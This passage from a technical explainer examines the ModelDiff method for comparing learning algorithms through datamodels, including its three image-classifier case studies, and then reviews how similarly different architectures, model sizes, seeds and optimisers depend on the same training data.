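The single target in the top row has by far the longest residual, and the first component of the residuals is $u = (1, 0)$, which puts all its weight on the first training image. The sum of squares along $u$ is 1 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.44 for algorithm 1 and 0 + 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 for algorithm 2, a gap of −0.12. This component therefore matters slightly more to algorithm 2, even though the residuals are meant to capture what is specific to algorithm 1.

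The remedy is simple, because computing $\Delta(u)$ takes one matrix multiplication per algorithm. Shah and colleagues plot the variance that each training direction explains under both algorithms. In all three of their comparisons, the top 100 components of the residuals explained more variance for the algorithm they came from than for the other. So the problem in the table does not seem to have arisen for the directions they studied.

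A positive gap is still weaker evidence than it seems, because estimation errors can contribute to it. In the yacht example, the residual is orthogonal to algorithm 2's datamodel by construction, so that target would add 0.59 to one side of the gap and nothing to the other even if the two datamodels differed only because of estimation errors. Computing the components on half of the test examples and the gap on the other half would help if the errors were independent across targets. Errors common to all targets under one algorithm would still affect the gap, and only a separate pool of models would reveal them.

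### From a group of images to a feature

The proposition concerns changes to the training set, while a distinguishing transformation changes an input. No theorem connects the two, so a person has to look at the distinguishing subpopulation, name a feature, and turn it into an edit to the input. The tutorial *Data attribution in the wild* makes the same point about attribution in general: it helps generate hypotheses that could explain a prediction, but does not directly explain the prediction itself.

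The simplest way to see what the images in a distinguishing subpopulation share is to compare them with random images of the same class. Shah and colleagues found that most of the images in such a subpopulation usually belong to one class, so the most obvious thing they share is the class itself. It is easier to see that the ten boats in the subpopulation are all on bright blue water when they are shown next to ten random boats.

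The training images offer further clues, and Shah and colleagues use a quantity called relative influence to choose which ones to examine. For a group $G$ of test examples, they first add up the sizes of training example $k$'s weights under each algorithm, and then take the difference:

$$r_k = \left|\;\sum_{j \in G} \left|\theta^{(1)}_{jk}\right| - \sum_{j \in G} \left|\theta^{(2)}_{jk}\right|\;\right|$$

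For a group of two yachts, the calculation might look like this:

| Training photograph | Weights, algorithm 1 | Weights, algorithm 2 | Totals | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht on blue water | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.7 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0 |
| Ferry on blue water | 0.6, 0.5 | 0, 0.1 | 1.1 and 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Seaplane on blue water | −0.3, −0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 |

The ferry ranks first, as we would hope. Unlike the residual, relative influence gives no weight to the yacht, which both algorithms depend on equally, so it is easier to interpret one photograph at a time. But it ignores whether an influence is positive or negative, so it misses the seaplane, which hurts algorithm 1's predictions and helps algorithm 2's. Shah and colleagues describe the approach as heuristic.

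It proved most useful on CIFAR-10, where the photographs are too small to show much detail. One subpopulation consisted of two-coloured dogs, and Shah and colleagues could not settle on a single feature from the pictures alone. The training images with high relative influence included black-and-white objects from other classes, which suggested that the colour pattern mattered rather than anything specific to dogs. A feature that links classes would be hard to find by looking only at the subpopulation.

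CLIP can suggest words for the shared feature. The procedure uses CLIP to embed all the images and about 20,000 common English words in the same space, then computes the cosine similarity between each image and each word. It averages each word's similarity over the subpopulation and over the whole dataset. The words with the largest difference between the two averages become candidate captions.

For a Waterbirds subpopulation that Shah and colleagues had described as yellow, the words included "yellow", "lemon" and "sulphur". For one they had described by the human faces in the background, the words included "florists", "faces" and "counselors". The method does well on colour, but in the second case a person still has to recognise faces as the common element, because florists and counselors are not useful features to test in a bird classifier.

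These captions describe only the pictures, so CLIP would suggest "yellow" for a group of yellow birds whether or not either algorithm uses colour. The procedure also compares the subpopulation with the entire dataset rather than with other images of the same class, so some words may only describe the class. Both problems are manageable if the captions are used only as a source of ideas for the next step, which is how Shah and colleagues use them.

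Researchers also use their judgement to choose which training directions to test. Shah and colleagues pursued two in each comparison: the second and fifth components in one, the first and second in another, and the third component from each set of residuals in the last. An appendix shows images for the other leading components, but they did not turn those into edits, so it is unclear how often a leading component yields a feature that passes the test.

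### Testing the feature by editing inputs

The final step tests whether the guessed feature meets the definition. Shah and colleagues add the feature to the test images, either as a small patch or as a faint pattern over the whole picture, and measure how much the models' confidence in the relevant label changes. They average this change over all test images and 500 models from each algorithm, then repeat the test with larger patches or stronger patterns. If the guess is right, the effect should be larger for algorithm 1, and the difference between the algorithms should grow with the strength of the edit.

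This test is valuable because it does not use the datamodels. If a training direction were produced by noise, or a person had only imagined a feature, we would have no particular reason to expect it to affect one algorithm's models more than the other's. The test also applies to images outside the subpopulation, so it can show that a feature affects predictions generally, not just for a few unusual photographs.

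However, an edit may affect two algorithms differently just because one produces networks that are more easily disturbed by any foreign patch. To test this in the boat example, one could paste in patches of grass or plain red as well as water. If only water raised the confidence in "boat" more for algorithm 1 than for algorithm 2, general sensitivity to patches would not explain the result.

Adding water to images also shows only that it can push a network towards "boat". The network might still classify the original yachts by their hulls. To test whether the networks depend on water for the yacht subpopulation that suggested the feature, one could remove the water from those photographs and check whether algorithm 1's margins fall further than algorithm 2's.

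## What did ModelDiff find in its three comparisons?

Shah and colleagues applied ModelDiff to three common choices in training an image classifier: whether to augment the training images, whether to start from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, and how to set the optimiser. In each comparison, they tested two features by editing photographs.

| | Augmentation | Pre-training | Optimiser settings |
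|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Living17 | Waterbirds | CIFAR-10 |
| Training images | 88,400 | 4,795 | 50,000 |
| Test images | 3,400 | 5,794 | 10,000 |
| Architecture | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-9 |
| Algorithm 1 | With augmentation | Pre-trained on ImageNet | High gradient noise |
| Accuracy | 89.2% | 89.1% | 93.3% |
| Algorithm 2 | Without augmentation | Trained from scratch | Low gradient noise |
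| Accuracy | 81.9% | 63.6% | 89.5% |
| Models per algorithm | 120,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The Waterbirds regressions used about ten networks per datamodel weight, compared with 1.4 on Living17 and one on CIFAR-10, so the Waterbirds datamodels are probably the most precise. One network per weight may still be enough, because the test with 5,000 Waterbirds networks had roughly that ratio.

The effects below are percentage-point changes in average confidence, the probability a network assigns to a given label. Each average covers 500 networks per algorithm, so a few unusual training runs could hardly explain the differences.

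### Augmentation: spider webs and yellow spots

One algorithm trained on the unaltered Living17 animal photographs. The other used standard augmentation, which randomly flips the photographs and enlarges random crops to full size.

The second principal component of the residual datamodels for augmentation corresponded to a group of spider photographs. All of them have a web in the background, unlike random spider photographs from the same dataset. The fifth component corresponded to photographs of salamanders with yellow spots on black skin. The training images with the highest relative influence fit both guesses, since they show web-like patterns for the spiders and yellow-and-black textures for the salamanders.

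Shah and colleagues then laid a greyscale web over every test image. At 30% opacity, the web raised confidence in "spider" by 11 percentage points for networks trained with augmentation and by 1 point for those trained without it. A pattern of yellow dots at the same opacity raised confidence in "salamander" by 14 and 2 points, respectively. With 17 equally common classes, average confidence in any one label should start at about 6%, so the web nearly tripled confidence in "spider" for the augmented networks.

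Random cropping is a plausible cause. By default, a crop can cover as little as 8% of the original picture, so a crop from a photograph of a spider may contain only web. Its label is still "spider", which teaches the network to predict "spider" from a web alone. Without augmentation, the training image always includes the spider too.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Shah and colleagues varied the smallest crop allowed, from the whole picture down to 8% of it, and reported that networks trained with smaller crops responded more strongly to both edits. One figure caption states the opposite, but that would contradict the main result, because a crop of the whole picture means no cropping. The experiment does not directly show that crops without spiders cause the effect. One could test this by discarding those crops and checking whether the effect disappears.

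According to *Understanding the Class-Specific Effects of Data Augmentations*, augmentation that improves average accuracy on ImageNet can lower accuracy on individual classes by as much as 20%. Most of the affected classes are ambiguous, appear together in the same pictures, or differ only in fine details. This is consistent with an effect of augmentation specific to spiders or salamanders, but the paper measured accuracy and did not test whether networks rely on webs or spots.

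### Pre-training: yellow and human faces

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of one set of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another. Shah and colleagues compared networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on Waterbirds with networks trained on Waterbirds from scratch. Neither algorithm used data augmentation.

This is the only comparison in which they tested a feature from each side. For the networks trained from scratch, the third component of the residuals led to land birds that are yellow or have something yellow in the background. For the pre-trained networks, the third component led to land birds with human faces in the background. (Two captions in the appendix swap these components, but the text and the measured effects agree on which algorithm uses which feature.)

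For the first test, they pasted a yellow square 40 pixels wide onto each image, covering about 3% of it. Confidence in "land bird" rose by 12 points for the networks trained from scratch and fell by about 4 points for the pre-trained ones. For the second, they cropped about 300 faces from ImageNet validation photographs and pasted them into the backgrounds to avoid covering the bird. Confidence in "land bird" rose by up to 4 points for the pre-trained networks and barely changed for the others.

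These results suggest that pre-training can weaken one shortcut and strengthen another. Shah and colleagues note that earlier studies found pre-training can make models more robust to spurious features but can also pass on spurious correlations from the larger dataset. They also repeated both edits on a pre-trained ResNet-18. Like the pre-trained ResNet-50, it responded to faces but not to yellow, so the pattern is not limited to one network size.

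The reason the pre-trained networks link faces with land birds is less clear. ImageNet has no label for land birds as a group, so the link presumably comes from Waterbirds itself. Perhaps its photographs of land contain more people than its photographs of water, and networks that can already detect faces learn to associate them with land birds. The test faces also came from ImageNet photographs, which may make them easier for the pre-trained networks to recognise. Repeating the edit with faces from another collection would test for this.

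The networks trained from scratch are a poor reference for the effect of pre-training. Their average accuracy is 63.6%, but always guessing "land bird" would score about 78%, the share of land birds in the standard Waterbirds test set. Classifying only by background would score about 50%, because half of the test images of each kind of bird have a mismatched background. The networks probably rely heavily on the background, since their accuracy on the worst group is only 5.7%.

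(The main text gives their average as 63.9%. In the appendix, 63.9% is instead the worst-group accuracy of the pre-trained networks, so Shah and colleagues probably copied the wrong number into the main text. The difference is too small to matter here.)

The yellow square still shows a real difference between the two algorithms as defined. But the cause may simply be that networks rely less on colour once they can recognise birds, in which case any other way of reaching 89% accuracy would have the same effect. One could test this by stopping the pre-trained networks' fine-tuning at about 64% accuracy, then repeating the edit.

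### Gradient noise: black-and-white patches and rectangles

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the optimiser in all three comparisons, adjusts a network using a small random batch of training images at a time. Each adjustment is partly random, and the randomness increases with larger steps and smaller batches. Shah and colleagues compared two settings on CIFAR-10:

| | High noise | Low noise |
|---|---|---|
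| Initial step size | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Change in step size | Halved every 20 passes through the data | None |
| Batch size | 256 | 1,024 |

By a common rule of thumb, the noise is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size, so it starts 20 times as high under the first setting. But after 80 passes the step size has fallen to 0.00625, and the noise is only 1.25 times as high. Training lasts at most 100 passes, so most of the difference in noise occurs early. Only one of the algorithms reduces its step size, so the comparison also mixes the effect of that reduction with the effect of noise.

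Both features came from the residuals for low noise. The first component led to the two-coloured dogs mentioned earlier, and the second to front views of trucks with box-shaped cabins and cargo areas. The training images with high relative influence on the trucks had high-contrast rectangles in the background.

A black-and-white patch 6 pixels wide raised confidence in "dog" by 14 points for low-noise networks and 9 points for high-noise networks. A patch 8 pixels wide with two high-contrast rectangles raised confidence in "truck" by 7 and 2 points, respectively. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so these patches cover about 4% and 6% of the picture.

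The result for dogs is the weakest of the six. A distinguishing transformation should have little effect on the second algorithm's models, but here the effect is 9 points. Both algorithms seem to use the feature, though one uses it more than the other.

The patch also does not isolate texture. Shah and colleagues hypothesized that low-noise networks rely on black-and-white texture, but they designed the patch to look roughly like the nose of a black-and-white dog, so a network could respond to the nose's shape and ignore the texture. The rectangles have a similar problem, because they resemble windows, which trucks have. A checkerboard patch and a nose in other colours would help separate texture from shape.

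Shah and colleagues relate their findings to a theory by Yuanzhi Li, Colin Wei and Tengyu Ma that the initial step size affects how much a network memorises patterns that are easy to fit but generalise badly. Simple patches are patterns of this kind, and the low-noise networks are less accurate, but the experiment does not show that relying on these two patterns causes the lower accuracy.

### How large are the effects?

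The introduction, main text and figure captions of Shah and colleagues' paper give different values for the same edits. The table below uses the values from the main text, which usually states the strength of the edit, and lists the others separately. In each pair, the first number is for the algorithm that relies more on the feature.

| Edit | Label | Strength | Effect | Other reported values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
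| Spider web | Spider | 30% opacity | +11 / +1 | +13 / +1, +15 / +1 |
| Yellow dots | Salamander | 30% opacity | +14 / +2 | None |
| Yellow square | Land bird | 40 pixels | +12 / fall | +12 / −4, +9 / −2 |
| Human face | Land bird | Not stated | Up to +4 / about 0 | +4 / −1, +3 / 0 |
| Black-and-white patch | Dog | 6 pixels | +14 / +9 | +11 / +8 |
| Rectangles | Truck | 8 pixels | +7 / +2 | +5.5 / +1.5 |

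The differences may come from edits of different strengths, since stronger edits widened the gap between the algorithms in all six cases. It is safest to say that the spider web raised confidence by 11 to 15 points with augmentation and by about 1 point without it. In each case, the same algorithm responds more whichever value is used.

According to one caption in the appendix, networks trained with higher SGD noise are more sensitive to the two CIFAR-10 patches. The text beside it and all the reported numbers show the opposite, so the caption is almost certainly a mistake.

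### What remains when the algorithms agree

Most of the training directions barely changed when Shah and colleagues left out the images that the two algorithms usually classify differently. For each feature, the cosine between the old and new directions was:

| Feature | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Spider web | 0.999 |
| Yellow dots | 0.998 |
| Yellow | 0.977 |
| Human faces | 0.740 |
| Black-and-white texture | 0.998 |
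| Rectangles | 0.999 |

Human faces are the exception. Their cosine is 0.740, an angle of 42 degrees, so the original direction depended considerably on images that the two algorithms classify differently. Shah and colleagues report that the new direction still leads to photographs with faces, but they judged this by looking at the pictures. The effect of the edit is better evidence for this feature.

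The check does not rule out an influence of accuracy, because removing images does nothing to make a weak network stronger.

### What else could explain the effects of the edits?

In all three comparisons, one algorithm is more accurate than the other, by 4 to 25 points. This matters because Shah and colleagues measure changes in confidence, which depend on how sure a network was to begin with. Suppose that two networks choose between "frog" and "dog", and that a patch moves both of them towards "dog" by exactly one unit of margin:

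| | Margin for "frog" | Confidence in "dog" before | Confidence in "dog" after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure network | 0.5 | 38% | 62% | +24 points |
| Confident network | 4 | 2% | 5% | +3 points |

The patch is equally strong evidence for both networks, but its effect appears eight times as large in the less confident one. If less accurate networks are generally less confident, they will look more sensitive to any feature they use.

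This could explain some or all of the gap on CIFAR-10, where the less accurate algorithm responds more to both patches. It cannot easily explain the results on Living17, where the more accurate algorithm responds more, or the response to faces on Waterbirds. It also doesn't explain why the yellow square moves the two Waterbirds algorithms in opposite directions. Reporting changes in margin as well as confidence would largely resolve this question, and Shah and colleagues' definition allows it.

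Waterbirds also provides the best evidence that the algorithms don't differ simply because one is more sensitive to foreign patches in general. The networks trained from scratch respond to yellow but not to faces, while the pre-trained networks respond to faces but do not treat yellow as a sign of a land bird, so each edit serves as a control for the other.

The other two comparisons lack such a contrast, because both edits affect the same algorithm more. There is still some evidence against this explanation. A network's confidence over all labels adds up to 100%, so a pattern that merely disrupted its predictions would not consistently raise its confidence in the label that Shah and colleagues had predicted. The augmented networks must therefore link webs with spiders to some degree. It is less certain that the link is 11 times as strong as in the other networks, as one might infer from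 the raw numbers.

Selection is harder to rule out, because only six of the 17 leading components shown in the appendix led to tested features.

The components chosen for testing also give a one-sided picture of each design choice. Augmentation strengthens both Living17 features, and low noise strengthens both CIFAR-10 features. ModelDiff produces components for the features that networks without augmentation rely on more, too, but nobody tested those. These examples therefore don't show that augmentation makes networks more dependent on shortcuts overall.

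Not all six features are clearly spurious. Webs and human faces are not part of the labelled animal, but some salamanders have yellow spots, many land birds are yellow, and trucks have rectangular parts. The edits show that networks respond to these features even on the wrong object, which is a weakness, but using yellow spots to recognise a spotted salamander may be reasonable.

Shah and colleagues did not remove webs from photographs of spiders, so it is unknown how important webs are for recognising real spiders. They also did not test the training directions by retraining, as Ilyas and colleagues did for the components of ordinary datamodels. One could do this by removing the training photographs with the most web-like patterns, retraining, and checking whether margins on the spider subpopulation fall further with augmentation than without.

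### Replications and later uses

No independent group appears to have replicated these case studies. Park and colleagues redid the Living17 comparison using TRAK, but three of the five TRAK authors also worked on ModelDiff.

Shah and colleagues published ModelDiff at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023 with the same three case studies, and Shah's 2025 master's thesis adds no new ones.

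A later paper, *DiG IN* (Augustin, 2024), uses a diffusion model to generate images that reveal unexpected differences between classifiers. Such images could reduce the need for hand-made patches, which are a weakness of the ModelDiff experiments. But an image on which two classifiers disagree does not by itself identify the training examples behind the disagreement.

The term "model diffing" has a separate origin from ModelDiff. According to GreaterWrong's *Model Diffing*, a reference page last edited in February 2026, the phrase comes from a post about the researcher Chris Olah's views on AI safety, and Anthropic's interpretability team later popularised it. It means reviewing how a model has changed from an earlier version, much as programmers review changes to code. The page links to the ModelDiff paper only as an example of a similar technique.

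Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents a tool for finding behavioural differences in new models. Its motivation is similar to ModelDiff's, which is that tests written by people cover only the problems they have thought of. However, the tool is meant for auditing particular new models, not for comparing learning algorithms.

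## Do different architectures and model sizes depend on the same training data?

ModelDiff looks for particular features that one algorithm's models use more than another's. We can also ask how similarly two algorithms' models depend on the training data overall. The answer determines whether datamodels fitted to small networks, which take less compute to train, can substitute for those of large ones.

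### The average cosine between datamodels

Shah and colleagues propose an overall score in an appendix. Each test example $x$ has one datamodel under each algorithm, and the score is the cosine between them:

$$c(x) = \frac{\theta^{(1)}_x \cdot \theta^{(2)}_x}{\lVert \theta^{(1)}_x \rVert \, \lVert \theta^{(2)}_x \rVert}$$

$c(x)$ is 1 if both algorithms depend on the same training examples in the same proportions. Shah and colleagues compare averages of $c(x)$ and also plot its distribution over the test set. The distribution is useful because an average of 0.5 could mean moderate agreement on every example, or perfect agreement on half of them and none on the rest.

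On Waterbirds, the datamodels of ResNet-50 networks pre-trained on ImageNet were closer, on average, to those of pre-trained ResNet-18 networks than to those of ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch or pre-trained on synthetic images. On CIFAR-10, the datamodels of ResNet-9 networks trained with high gradient noise were closer to those of narrower ResNet-9 networks trained with high noise than to those of ResNet-9 networks trained with low noise.

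In both cases, changing the network's size mattered less than changing how it was trained. This fits the earlier editing experiment, in which a pre-trained ResNet-18 responded to faces and yellow squares much as the pre-trained ResNet-50 did. But all these networks are ResNets, so the comparison provides little evidence about other architectures. On Waterbirds, the networks trained from scratch are also far less accurate than the pre-trained ones, and this alone could lower the cosine.

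### Why identical algorithms score below 1

Errors in the estimated weights lower the cosine between two datamodels, so a cosine below 1 does not show that the algorithms differ. Suppose the true datamodel of a target is (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), and we estimate it twice from separate pools of networks trained with the same algorithm. The estimates are (0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0.5). Their dot product is 1 and each has a length of 1.118, so their cosine is 0.80.

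The following table compares the first estimate with three others.

| Compared with | True datamodel | Estimate | True cosine | Estimated cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.80 |
| Slightly different algorithm | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0.5) | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Different algorithm, same dependence, more noise | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.63 |

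A cosine of 0.77 would look like a considerable difference without the first row. The last row is even more misleading, because the algorithm that seems most different depends on exactly the same training data.

A comparison therefore needs a baseline for each algorithm, which is the cosine between two independent estimates of its datamodels. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the baselines, and the errors are independent and roughly at right angles to the true weights, then

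$$c_{\text{estimated}} \approx c_{\text{true}} \sqrt{b_1 b_2}$$

In the second row, both baselines are 0.80, and dividing 0.77 by 0.80 gives 0.96. In the third, the noisier algorithm has a baseline of 0.50, and $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.5}$ is 0.63, so the corrected cosine is 1. Each baseline must use as many networks as the comparison. The correction is only approximate for datamodels fitted with an L1 penalty, because the penalty tends to remove the same small weights from both estimates. The two estimates can then be closer to each other than either is to the true weights.

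Shah and colleagues nearly supply a baseline for Waterbirds. Their datamodels estimated from 5,000 and from 50,000 networks had an average cosine above 0.9. This is not a true baseline, because the two pools differ in size and the smaller one may be part of the larger one. But if the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of networks, a cosine of 0.9 implies a baseline of about 0.8 for 5,000 networks and at least 0.97 for 50,000, whether or not the pools overlap. Estimation noise should therefore explain little of the Waterbirds result, unless the datamodels of the networks trained from scratch are much noisier.

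The CIFAR-10 result is less certain, because its datamodels were estimated from about as few networks per weight as the Waterbirds datamodels estimated from 5,000 networks. If the noise is similar, even the datamodels of identical algorithms would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.8. The reported order can still be correct if the datamodels of the narrow networks and the low-noise networks are about equally noisy.

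### Comparing different architectures

Feldman and Zhang compared architectures on CIFAR-100 by estimating influences from 2,000 networks each of ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet-100. As a baseline, they also compared two separate sets of 2,000 ResNet-50 networks. For each set of networks, they listed the high-influence pairs. Each pair is a training image and a test image of the same class, where the networks largely memorise the training image and including it in training raises the probability of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

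They then measured the overlap between two lists by the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pairs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The two ResNet-50 lists had 1,095 and 1,062 pairs. About 82% of each list also appeared on the other, for a Jaccard similarity of about 0.7. Identical algorithms should score at about this level, partly because pairs near the threshold make or miss the list by chance.

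Feldman and Zhang also report high overlap between the lists for different architectures. The differences between lists closely matched the differences in accuracy, and Feldman and Zhang suggest that the choice of architecture may matter little among networks of similar accuracy. Some link with accuracy is unavoidable because they measured influence on correctness. If a network never classifies a test image correctly, no training image can have any influence on that test image by this measure.

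This is the best-controlled comparison of architectures, but it covers only the strongest influences of single images. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 are almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which any good network could use. Such pairs make up less than a fifth of the list, but most of the others also look very similar. A subpopulation may depend on hundreds of training images with small weights, and these pairs don't show whether architectures agree on those weaker influences.

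To test groups of images, Ilyas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on the CIFAR-10 training sets from their earlier removal experiment, using the same hyperparameters. They then compared the changes in margin with the predictions of datamodels fitted to ResNet-9. The predictions remained accurate, but somewhat less so than for ResNet-9 itself.

The design makes agreement more likely in two ways. Many of the removed groups were those with the largest ResNet-9 weights, so training images that matter only to ResNet-18 may never have been removed. The effect of removing a group is also a sum over its images, which can hide differences in their individual weights. Suppose two boat photographs have weights of 3.0 and 0.5 under one architecture, and 0.5 and 3.0 under another. Removing both lowers the margin by 3.5 under either architecture, but the cosine similarity between the two datamodels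 is only 0.32.

### Small and large models

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, studied model size on a much wider scale. For language models, they first studied whole collections of text instead of individual texts. They trained small and large models on ten collections and checked whether those that gave the small models a low loss also gave the large ones a low loss.

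Six collections came from single sources, such as books or Wikipedia. The other four came from methods for selecting training data, including one that picks the most harmful texts. The large models had 760 million parameters and the smallest had about 40 million. Smaller models also trained on less text, so the smallest used 370 times less compute than the large ones.

The losses of small and large models were highly correlated on most of the six test sets, even when the small models had 57 million parameters and used 175 times less compute. (An appendix says the small models in the same comparison had 80 million parameters and used 85 times less compute.) On HellaSwag and COPA, which test everyday reasoning, some small models answered no better than chance, but their losses still correlated with those of the large models. The correlation was weaker for the smallest models on SQuAD and TriviaQA,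 which test question answering, and for many individual SQuAD questions.

These correlations show that small and large models benefit from the same kinds of text. They are weak evidence about individual training examples, because each correlation is calculated from ten very different collections. For example, a model of any size would probably learn more about ordinary prose from books than from programmers' documentation.

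For images, Khaddaj and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths and computed TRAK scores for individual training examples at each width. They then used the linear datamodeling score to measure how well each width's scores predicted the outputs of the widest networks when trained on random subsets of the data.

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, narrowest network | 0.24 million | 0.045 million |
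| Parameters, widest network | 181 million | 714 million |
| Result | Score falls from 0.21 to 0.19 at most | Large drop only for networks over 1,000 times smaller |

As a baseline, the widest networks' own scores reached only 0.21 on ImageNet, so 0.19 is nearly as good as the method can do at any width. This is useful for anyone who wants to get attribution scores for a large network without much compute.

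Two predictors that each have a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual outputs may capture different parts of them, so these correlations do not show that the two sets of scores are alike. If the predictors' errors are independent, the correlation between the two predictors is only 0.21 × 0.19, or 0.04. Khaddaj and colleagues show that networks of different widths share many of their most helpful and most harmful training images, but they illustrate this with pictures for a few targets.

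They also ran a small test by retraining, which avoids errors in the attribution scores. For four CIFAR-10 test images, they trained networks at a quarter of the standard width and others at twice the standard width on many reduced training sets. Some sets lacked up to 10% of the images, chosen at random, by TRAK score or by similarity to the target. Others lacked 25% to 75% of the target's class. The two kinds of network had linearly related margins for all four targets, despite a 64-fold difference in parameters. Removing most of a class would hurt any network, so the smaller removals are more informative.

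Choosing training data for a language model is a more demanding use of the scores. Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores with models of 125 to 760 million parameters, selected the most helpful texts, and trained a 760-million-parameter model on them. The selected texts worked much better than random ones, whichever model size was used to compute the scores. But the benefit began to shrink when the small model used about a quarter of the large model's compute, whereas the two models' losses on whole collections still agreed when the small model used 1/175 of the compute. Small models may therefore be more useful for choosing a source of text than for choosing individual texts.

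### Random seeds, optimisers and stages of training

Attribution scores from a few trained networks need a baseline even more than datamodels do, because they average over far fewer runs. *f-INE* (2025) compares influence functions, TRAK and TracIn across random seeds that change only the order of the training data. The sets of examples each method selected had low Jaccard similarity between runs. The paper proposes a method that treats influence as a difference between two distributions of outcomes, and reports that it is much more consistent.

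*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) reports more stable scores for models that learn to analyse tables of data from synthetic examples. It compares variants of the same model with different seeds or from different points in training. The stability score was higher when the influences of individual training tasks were combined according to the process that generated the tasks:

| Method | Individual tasks | Grouped by generating process |
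|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of representations | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The paper attributes the instability to tasks that can partly replace one another, so a small change in the estimate changes their order. Two near-duplicate photographs of a boat could likewise swap ranks without changing the total credit given to boats. This suggests comparing architectures by the total weight they give to groups of similar training examples, as well as by the cosine between individual weights. A stable method is not necessarily correct. The paper notes that influence functions and TracIn can each give repeatable results but disagree about which tasks matter.

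Optimisers create a further difficulty because gradient-based methods assume a particular rule for how training updates the parameters. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) tests two versions of an influence formula, one for SGD and one for AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. The AdamW version was between 10% and over 300% more accurate for models trained with AdamW, and the SGD version was better by a similar margin for models trained with SGD. Anyone who compares the two optimisers with a single formula would therefore get less accurate scores for one of them, and could mistake the errors for a real difference in the training data each relies on. Datamodels fitted by regression avoid this problem because they treat training as a black box.

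Even with exact scores, the answer can depend on when training stops. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small linear network to list the properties of animals and plants. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds. Training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow" in the first stage, because both are animals, and hurt it in the second. Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern by retraining without "dog" and tracking the loss on other items throughout training. They also tried leaving out an item for only a short period, and the effect was largest when the item's estimated influence peaked.

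Similar reversals appear in Pythia, a family of language models with saved versions from many points in training. For example, opening and closing brackets helped the model predict each other early in training but had the opposite effect later. These results come from correlations between losses under small random changes to the parameters, much like the loss kernel, and not from retraining Pythia.

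Two architectures could therefore learn the same things in the same order and still have different datamodels, if one has learned more by the end of training. This would also explain why Feldman and Zhang found larger differences between architectures whose accuracies were further apart. Comparing datamodels at several points in training would show whether one architecture is simply ahead of the other or the two depend on different data throughout.
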